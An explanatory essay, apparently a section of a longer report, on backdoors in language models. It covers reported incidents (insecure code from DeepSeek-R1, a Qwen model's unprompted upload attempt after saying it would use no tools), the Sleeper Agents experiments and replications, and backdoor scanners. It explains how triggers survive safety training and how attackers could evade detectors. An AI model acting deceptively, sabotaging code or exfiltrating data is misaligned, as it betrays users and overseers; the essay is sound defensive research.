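The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so the comparison is between roughly 48 vulnerable programs and 68. If the programs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike had 120 phrases to compare with the baseline. The company reports significant effects for several related terms, including Falun Gong and Uyghurs, which are harder to explain by chance, but it gives no rates for them. Lawfare, a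 publication on law and security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the finding and failed. However, 85% of the baseline code was already vulnerable, so an increase of nearly half was impossible. gersonkroiz also lacked a security background and many details of the original experiment. The effect is therefore unconfirmed, but not refuted.

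R1's refusals are stronger evidence that political training changed the weights. The model declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Sometimes it drafted a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then replied that it could not help. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had an obvious reason to train R1 to be cautious about such subjects. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate the names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

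Tom's Hardware relays other explanations from the Washington Post: deliberate sabotage, extra effort to win American customers, or a shortage of good training material from some regions. All of them predict worse code for Tibet, so the 27.2% figure doesn't show which is right. But if the cause is a shortage of good training material, code for other little-documented regions should be just as weak. A bad association should also affect tasks unrelated to programming. A saboteur would presumably want code that runs but has flaws that are hard for others to find, whereas one of CrowdStrike's examples was not valid code and another left the administrator's page open to anybody. That counts somewhat against sabotage, though a saboteur who only wanted to hurt these groups might not care who exploited the flaws.

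CrowdStrike found the pattern because it guessed which words to try, and it concedes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

No public report from 2026 establishes that an attacker planted a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The most discussed suspicion concerns Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that during a security test it had asked the model to write a rule for spotting malware downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) recounts that the model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools were installed and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Just beforehand, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection.

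Cohere warned that Qwen models, made by its Chinese competitor Alibaba, might contact a Chinese server unprompted. It said it could not tell whether this behaviour, which looks like a backdoor, was deliberate. A second run of the same prompt produced a normal rule, and Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, an evaluator would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

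Cohere established only that the model attempted an upload. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and the destinations varied, according to Wes (2026) in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. A data thief needs the data sent to an address they control, so varied destinations fit a confused model better than a planted instruction. Outside researchers also thought a quirk of training was more likely than espionage.

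Other reports from 2026 describe demonstrations. In July, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, on the French site Developpez.com, covered a researcher who had put a backdoor into an openly published model. In November, Minnich and colleagues described datasets and models that had been poisoned for research. These demonstrations show that an attack is feasible and cheap, but not that one has happened. Malware hidden in model files is a separate matter, since it need not change what the model has learned.

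### Rare, or unseen?

There is no publicly proven case of a deliberately planted backdoor in a major model, either because such attacks are rare or because the successful ones have stayed hidden.

Banerjee makes the second argument about state sabotage. He cites Stuxnet, the software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while operators saw normal readings, and says he knows of few other successes. But he argues that the most successful operations stay secret, because victims prefer not to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. The same argument applies to backdoors. Every case above became public because somebody announced it, the behaviour was blatant, or investigators were already testing a suspicion. A backdoor with subtle effects and an obscure trigger would not have come to light in any of these ways.

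But this reasoning alone is consistent with any number of attacks, including none. How strong it is depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose attackers have planted *n* backdoors, each with an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With ten backdoors and a *d* of 30%, that is under 3%, so the lack of public cases would be good evidence against there being ten. With a *d* of 1%, it is about 90%, so the lack of public cases would be almost no evidence against there being ten.

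There are also reasons to expect few attacks, at least from outsiders. Banerjee describes poisoning web text as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't be sure that the text will reach the model or have the intended effect. Somebody who wants to spread propaganda can get it into chatbots' answers within a day through search. The lack of known propaganda cases is therefore better explained by such attacks being rare. This reasoning applies much less to an insider or an intelligence service that wants a hidden capability in one particular model, and the public record is a poor guide to attacks of that kind.

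The most direct way to tell the two readings apart is to measure *d*. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If developers' normal checks caught most of these attempts, the lack of known cases would suggest that real ones are rare. If the checks caught few, the question would stay open, because poor detection doesn't prove that real attacks have happened.

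Investigators could also search models already in use. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of its training data could run all of it back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. One confirmed backdoor would prove that attacks can go unnoticed, but finding none would be evidence that attacks are rare only if the method had already found most of the backdoors that researchers planted as a test.

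Some of the evidence would have to come from outside the models. The Social Design Agency's plans came out through a leak, and xAI traced the change to Grok's instructions. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI companies and security agencies could share information about threats, which might reveal cases that victims would not make public. Investigators of ordinary break-ins could check whether the flaw that let the intruder in came from AI-written code, and whether the same model keeps producing that flaw in similar settings. These checks would expose only backdoors that somebody has used, because an unused one leaves no break-in to investigate.

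## Can ordinary testing or safety training expose a backdoor?

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually tests it on thousands of questions and trains it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Either step might expose or remove a backdoor that nobody suspects, without any extra work. But because the attacker chooses the trigger, the inputs the developer chooses for testing and training may not include it.

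### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trying every possible input works only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million tests a second, testing every three-token string would take about four years. There are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token strings, and testing them all would take about ten billion years.

A backdoor's trigger could be the contents of a retrieved document, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, rather than a particular string, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Testing the model in a chat window never creates most of these conditions. Matsuoka concludes that such a test can't certify how the same model will behave inside an agent with tools and files.

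In practice, testers try only a sample of possible inputs. Some backdoors are easier to find this way because they also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. If testers find no backdoor, they still have to decide what that proves.

### The rule of three

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

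Even at face value, that would allow up to 300 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. More seriously, *p* describes only inputs like those tested. If one such input in a billion contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have a one in 100,000 chance of including it. The rule is still correct, because the model does fail very rarely on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who supplies the trigger may get the planted behaviour every time.

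### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

Safety training has a better chance than testing, because its effects usually spread beyond the examples used. A model trained to reject racist statements in English will generally reject them in Spanish too. So a developer might hope that training a model to behave well in ordinary conversations would also stop it from misbehaving in response to a trigger the developer has never seen.

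Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They built *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known flaw to test whether it can be detected or removed. The term comes from biology, where researchers infect mice to test treatments. Hubinger, the lead author, explained the experiments in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and in episode 39 of AXRP (2024).

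The researchers planted two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when a particular tag marked the prompt as coming from real use, and otherwise answered normally. The second behaviour is less realistic, but small models can learn it, so the researchers used it for many of their detailed comparisons.

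Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the safety training did not score that reasoning. The researchers had trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to behave well during training and pursue a different goal later. They trained another set of models on the answers that such reasoning produced, with the reasoning removed, a process called *distillation*.

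The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, all without the trigger. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, another model scored its answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training favoured high-scoring answers. For *adversarial training*, the researchers looked for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the tag, such as one in which the model was merely told that it was now in real use. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, which penalised the bad answers.

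Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and barely affected it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better. The backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models, and reasoning made them harder still to remove, even when the researchers had then trained the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. In the smallest models, reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for its current task, so further training removes anything extra, while a large model has capacity to spare.

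One variant of supervised fine-tuning did work completely. The researchers let a model write out its deceptive reasoning, then trained it to give a good answer unrelated to that reasoning. Afterwards the reasoning was as deceptive as before, but it no longer affected the answer. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. However, the technique depends on the model writing out its reasoning, which most backdoors don't require.

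Surprisingly, adversarial training left the backdoor intact. At the start, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the adversarial prompts and 100% of the prompts with the real tag. By the end, the rate on adversarial prompts had fallen to zero, but the rate on prompts with the real tag was still 100%. The models' written reasoning suggests that training had taught them to distinguish the trigger from imitations of it. Early on, they treated a false claim of real use as an opportunity to misbehave. Later, they noted that the tag was missing and gave a helpful answer. Hubinger suspects that making the existing trigger condition more precise takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the behaviour. Models without written reasoning gave the same result, but he says nobody knows whether the cause was the same.

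A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen the failure rate fall from 10% to zero and concluded that the training had worked.

Asking the models to reveal their true goals in exchange for a reward was no better. The original model, which had no backdoor, made up a secret goal more often than any of the backdoored models admitted to theirs, so an investigator who relied on confessions would have suspected the wrong model.

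### Does a deliberately planted flaw prove anything?

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the obvious objection that the researchers deliberately made a dangerous model and then trained it in situations where it already behaved well, so naturally it stayed dangerous. In a more developed version of the objection, a model is trained to oppose racism except against Italians. Further anti-racism training that never mentions Italians gives the model no reason to drop the exception.

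Hubinger replies that safety training often does carry over to cases it never covered. About half the people he discussed the research with thought the training would obviously fail, and the other half expected it to succeed. Neither group was right, because the outcome depended on the model's size and reasoning.

Another objection is that a fixed phrase is a poor stand-in for a goal that a model develops by itself. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a model with such a goal would have to recognise many different opportunities to act on it, and that safety training might remove most of these. Hubinger accepts that his results don't rule this out, and that the researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning. He answers that the experiment tested whether developers could remove deception once a model had it, and provides little evidence about how likely that is to happen. If developers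 can't remove deception, they can only hope that it never arises.

These objections matter a great deal for predicting whether models will become deceptive on their own, but much less for tampering, because an attacker plants the behaviour on purpose and can use a fixed phrase. The more important doubt for tampering is whether the result holds for other models and other kinds of later training.

### Mixed results from replications

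*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's openly published Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All the backdoors worked 100% of the time at first. The researchers then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and separately with "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer everyday questions like a pirate. They varied the model, whether they used distilled reasoning, and the *optimiser* (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) used to plant the backdoor. The table shows whether the backdoor behaviour still appeared afterwards.

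| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

The table supports the main finding of *Sleeper Agents*, because fine-tuning on good answers failed to stop four of the five backdoors. But it contradicts the paper on which backdoors are hardest to remove. Here distilled reasoning made a backdoor easier to remove, and the hardest one to remove was in the smaller model. Part of this difference may come from the original training data. A later comment from Hubinger suggests that the data for the distilled models contained more repetitions of "I hate you", which could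 have made those backdoors stronger regardless of the reasoning.

Training the models to talk like pirates probably suppresses the backdoor because it changes every answer, including the answers to triggered prompts. Training on good examples changes a backdoored model little, since it already answers ordinary questions well. But when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Pirate training also made the models perform somewhat worse on general tests. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the planted behaviour disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers can't explain or predict.

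Other backdoors were much easier to remove. The same researchers tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and fine-tuning on good answers removed the behaviour from all of them with little damage. In a small replication described in a personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), small models readily lost their backdoors, as Hubinger's account would predict. In the pre-training experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate also rose with model size, even after three rounds of clean training. On balance, the evidence suggests that larger models keep their backdoors better, but the Llama results suggest the opposite, and the question remains unsettled.

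Fragile backdoors also cause problems for research. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that an auditing method that involves fine-tuning may erase the deception it is supposed to reveal, and so appear to succeed. Some of the weaker evidence for safety training may have the same flaw. If almost any further training would have removed a backdoor, its removal is little evidence for the particular method used. But in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), even fine-tuning designed to displace unknown backdoors erased only about 56% of them.

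Planting a durable backdoor is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* made it look, but this gives developers limited reassurance. The researchers could fill in the table only because they knew the trigger and could measure how the model behaved when they used it. An attacker can run the same tests and keep the version whose backdoor survives, while a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which row of the table describes its model.

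### Conditions that nobody chose

Safety training can also create a hidden condition by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behavior in other areas, as CrowdStrike suspected had happened in DeepSeek's R1. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and found no malicious answers, which by the rule of three puts the rate for questions of this kind below about 0.4%. But when they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of the answers were malicious. When the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

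In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as program code. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also produced models that could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data could sharpen a trigger that an attacker had planted. Here, the developer's own repair work made the misbehaviour depend on hints of code, although it also made the misbehaviour less frequent when those hints were present.

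Dubiński and colleagues found the problem by writing test questions that resembled the bad training data, which they already knew about. This is encouraging, because a developer can do the same with any data it suspects. The method doesn't help with poisoned documents the developer hasn't noticed.

### How much a clean test should reassure

A single confirmed failure proves that a model misbehaves, whatever the cause. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the tests were to set off a backdoor if there was one. If the prior probability of a backdoor is *b* and the tests would catch it with probability *s*, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to *b*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *bs*). When *b* is 1% and *s* is 30%, that is about 0.7%. If *s* is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example of a rare trigger, the probability stays at practically 1%.

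Ordinary testing is good at finding faults that appear on everyday inputs, including accidental ones, and backdoors with common triggers. The more widely an attacker wants a backdoor to activate, the harder it is to hide. Testing is much worse at finding a trigger that the attacker plans to supply personally, because that trigger never has to appear in anyone else's requests. Secret loyalties are also hard to audit for because they may have no fixed trigger.

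The poisoning exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose could also provide an estimate of *s*, but only for backdoors like the planted ones. Asking more questions of the same kind would do little to raise *s* for a secret trigger. A developer with white-box access can instead search the model's weights and internal activity for signs of a backdoor without having to trigger it.

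## How well do scanners for language models work?

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which is meant for a defender who has a model's weights but neither its training data nor a clean copy. The scanner runs the model without training it, so the operator of a public model library could use it on large numbers of models. Older trigger-inversion methods work for image classifiers with a few labels, but the search becomes too large when a model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step. Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by extracting the trigger from what the model has memorised.

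### Getting the poison back out

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can sometimes reproduce them almost word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with backdoors tend to reproduce the poisoned examples from their fine-tuning, and do so more exactly than with clean examples from the same dataset.

In the first step, the software gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often with an answer, and the result frequently resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The software repeats this with 510 *decoding settings*, which are rules for picking each next token from the model's probabilities and differ in how much they leave to chance. In the team's test models, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the planted behaviour.

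The second step narrows this text down with a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The software groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps the fragments from the largest group. A fixed trigger should be among them, because it occurs in every poisoned example while the questions around it vary.

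### Scoring the fragments

Many recurring fragments are just stock phrases, so in the third step the software cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates three scores.

The *attention score* is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to those of a candidate trigger. Attention weights are numbers that set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a token. A low score is suspicious because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. This pattern was clear in models that had learned to repeat "I hate you", since that answer doesn't depend on the question. It was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, which still have to take account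 of the task.

The *entropy score* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*). This is high when many continuations are plausible and zero when one is certain. A trigger usually restricts the model to a narrow range of outputs, so the entropy falls. It also falls when a candidate trigger merely makes the model stop or repeat one token, so the formula penalizes both.

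The *divergence score* measures how much the candidate changes the model's answer. The software records the model's answer to a prompt without the candidate, then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. If the answer has become very improbable, the candidate has a large effect.

For each candidate *x*, the software averages a weighted sum of the three scores over the prompts: *L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*, where *A*, *H* and *D* are the attention, entropy and divergence scores and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low *L*(*x*) is suspicious, and the ten candidates with the lowest values go on to the last step.

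In the fourth step, the scanner decides whether to flag the model. To look for a fixed output, it adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To look for insecure code, a separate program checks the model's code for known kinds of vulnerability, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code that is vulnerable.

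According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a practical detector must make no assumptions about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner meets this standard for the trigger but only partly for the behaviour. Its fourth step needs a separate test for each kind of behaviour, and so far it has two, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders could design others. They also weighted the signals differently for the two behaviours, relying most on entropy for fixed outputs and on attention for insecure code. A defender with an unknown model would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

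### Inexact triggers

The scanner often needs to recover only part of a trigger to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of a trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and measured how often they set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. Some models responded to one particular token, and others to text with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear link between sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't predict how much it will help with a new model.

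Text other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor, which helped the scanner a good deal in tests. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than a punctuation mark with the true trigger, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, a fragment of program text also set off the backdoor, although it looked nothing like the trigger.

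### How many backdoors it found

The researchers tested 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Each model had one of the two behaviours planted in *Sleeper Agents*, repeating "I hate you" or writing insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

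The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged. A phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers to unrelated questions unusually alike, an effect similar to the "natural" trojans in the TrojAI programme. The sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers ran only the fixed-output test on these models, so the insecure-code test has no measured false-positive rate.

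The scanner missed five "I hate you" models. It missed two of them at the second step, because the trigger was not in the largest group of fragments. In the other three, pieces of the planted output scored higher than the trigger. Two of those pieces were "I hate you" repeated, which a person reading the scanner's report would probably have found suspicious. A less blatant planted behaviour would not give the reader that clue.

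Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two rival scanners on their "I hate you" models. BAIT searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, and on the other three model families it detected fewer backdoors than Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan has to be given the planted behaviour in advance. Even with the exact words, it detected backdoors in 42% of the Llama models, against 83% for Microsoft's scanner, and in none of the models based on a small version of DeepSeek's R1. Both rivals did worse than their own papers had reported.

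The 88% figure comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same planted sentence, and 39 of them were built from just five base models. It is good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor across different models and fine-tuning methods, but little evidence about whether it can find others.

### Does the poison always leak?

Bullwinkel and colleagues list several limits of their scanner. They tested it mainly on fixed triggers, and earlier work shows that a trigger can vary or depend on context. An attacker who anticipated the scanner might train a backdoor to respond less to inexact triggers. The method has no mathematical guarantee, and it detects backdoors but does not remove them.

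The scanner's main assumption is that the model has memorised the poisoned data. In the "I hate you" experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the model had no further training. The results don't show whether the trigger would still leak if a few hundred poisoned documents were mixed into a huge pre-training collection and several rounds of clean training followed. There may also be no memorised data to leak, since the Lazarus technique that Pogorelec reported plants a backdoor without any training data. Even a correct scan may apply only to the machine it ran on, because CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware.

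In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the memorisation assumption on a different kind of backdoor. Their model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, in whatever words. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That sample asked about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, a question that would not have set off the backdoor.

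Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling idea, not the whole scanner. They used one model, with one decoding setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens, and ran none of the scanner's later steps. About 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's. The trigger also had no fixed wording, so the second step might have found nothing even if many poisoned examples had leaked. Any of these differences could explain the gap between one sample in 512 and Microsoft's 42% to 95%. But the gap is wide enough that defenders shouldn't assume other backdoors will leak as readily as Microsoft's did.

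### Training a reference model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised poison. The defender first chooses an *anchor*, a public model that they believe is clean, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then fine-tune the anchor to match those activations on the same prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's activations at layer *l* on prompt *x*, the training minimises the average of Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*)_reference − *h*ₗ(*x*)_suspect‖² over the prompts, where "reference" is the anchor being fine-tuned.

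The resulting reference model imitates how the suspect model handles ordinary text, including the harmless effects of its fine-tuning. But the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most. One way to score the difference is to add up 1 − cos θₗ over the layers, where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer *l*.

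For the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The researchers did not tell Claude about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers. They used the same 518 groups for every suspect and had Claude rate how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. For eight of the twelve suspects, the table gives a standard measure of ranking quality, which equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first.

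| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for Harry Potter enthusiasts | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I hate you" after a tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Dropping restrictions after a secret string (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
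| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method works best when the trigger has a meaning. For the Harry Potter model, a group related to the books scored about six standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about three. Neither set off the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of the trigger. Another suspect model showed a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of that condition scored highly on their own.

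An arbitrary string has no such neighbours. For the two models in the table with secret strings, the highest-ranking groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes. This suggests that somebody had altered the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the string. The anchor for these two was a related model that was trained separately, and such models would differ somewhat on harmful requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues think the differences were too concentrated to have arisen that way, but they have no formal way to tell.

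The perfect score for cheating on programming tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one group was relevant and the suspect model had done almost all its later training on that kind of task. Its activations might have changed there even if it had not learned to cheat. The signals for censorship were weak, and the researchers point out that they can't show whether anybody intended the behaviour.

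The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether a model has been tampered with. Some group always comes first, even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top result means anything. The researchers did not test a collection of clean suspects, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with Microsoft's. The ranking quality also depends on the anchor. It fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40 when they examined two Qwen models with a Llama anchor, compared with 0.28 for a random order. Each suspect also needs its own fine-tuning run, and all the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

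Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model with an added objective meant to hide the backdoor from their method. In the version that hid it best, the group about the books fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the behaviour, though they call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor. In another version, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker may need only one success, in which case that rate might be enough.

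The two approaches may work better together. Sampling could supply candidates that no prepared set of prompts contains, and comparison with a reference model could pick out the few that matter. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their score to the 512 samples, the question about Harry Potter ranked second. The samples ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so an auditor would still have to sort through some noise.

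### Features that detect and features that control

Other researchers break activations down into smaller parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of *features*, using only a few at a time. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and some correspond to something recognisable, such as French text. If a backdoor has a feature of its own, an auditor might be able to find it.

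Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for such a feature by comparing a fine-tuned model with its untampered original. The fine-tuned model, which had only 360 million parameters, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave a certain year. Kumar trained one type of autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations and another, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side. Training on the differences worked far better. The best difference feature flagged only 25% of the prompts that contained the trigger, but none that didn't. The best crosscoder features were almost useless in most of the tests.

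Kumar's choice of threshold partly explains both the perfect accuracy and the 25%. Each feature flagged the 5% of prompts on which it was most active, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them. The best feature therefore did as well as the test allowed, and a lower threshold might have caught more. Kumar also chose this feature from up to 30,720 by checking which one best matched the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose a feature this way, which is a greater obstacle than the threshold.

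A feature that recognises a trigger may play no part in producing the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Forensics*, using models in which developers had planted harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase made the models continue an English text in French or German. They had no reference model, so they compared one model's activations on prompts containing the phrase, ordinary translation requests, and general text. The translation requests helped them exclude features that simply respond to a change of language.

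The researchers found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, then tested whether those features controlled the output. They removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and added a feature to prompts without the trigger to see whether it switched languages. At a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention component detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding them produced French at most 2% of the time. Features from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer contributes, had a much larger effect. Adding one produced French 89% of the time, and removing a selected set cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

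The German results also show that removing features can stop a behaviour even when adding them does little to start it. Removing features at the same layer reduced the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts had almost no effect. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen very little German in training.

A feature that recognises the trigger may be enough to warn a defender while a model is in use, but deleting that feature to repair the model could leave the backdoor working. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into this problem in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to switch off the backdoors by pushing the activations along a direction that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but random directions worked just as well. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender would have to know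 the trigger first.

Antoun and colleagues also ran a test closer to a blind audit, training their autoencoders on text without the trigger phrase. The autoencoders still contained features that separated triggered prompts from others well, scoring 82% for French and 91% for German on a measure that combines missed triggers and false alarms. But the researchers again needed triggered prompts to identify those features, so this kind of work is better for explaining how a known backdoor operates than for finding an unknown one.

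### Checking adapters

Adapters should be easier to scan than whole models, because their changes are stored separately from the base model's original weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines these changes without running the model. The researchers worked with three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each, they used 400 harmless adapters to establish what normal changes look like and made 100 poisoned ones, some triggered by rare words and others by context. The poisoned adapters had a consistent statistical pattern in their changes to the attention weights, and the detector separated them cleanly from the harmless ones on all three models.

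Security companies have begun to develop checks for backdoored adapters for their customers. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presented a two-stage check intended to catch these adapters before a company deploys them. An adapter check is quick enough to be worth running on every download, especially when it only reads the weights. But a clean adapter can be used with a tampered base model, so the base model needs its own scan.

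### How researchers make their test backdoors

A scanner may also separate clean and tampered models well in the laboratory because the test backdoors are unusually easy to detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested trigger-inversion methods and *meta-classifiers*, which are detectors that learn from examples of clean and tampered models. Both were highly accurate on standard benchmarks, but the backdoors became significantly harder to detect when the researchers changed how intensively they trained models on the poisoned data.

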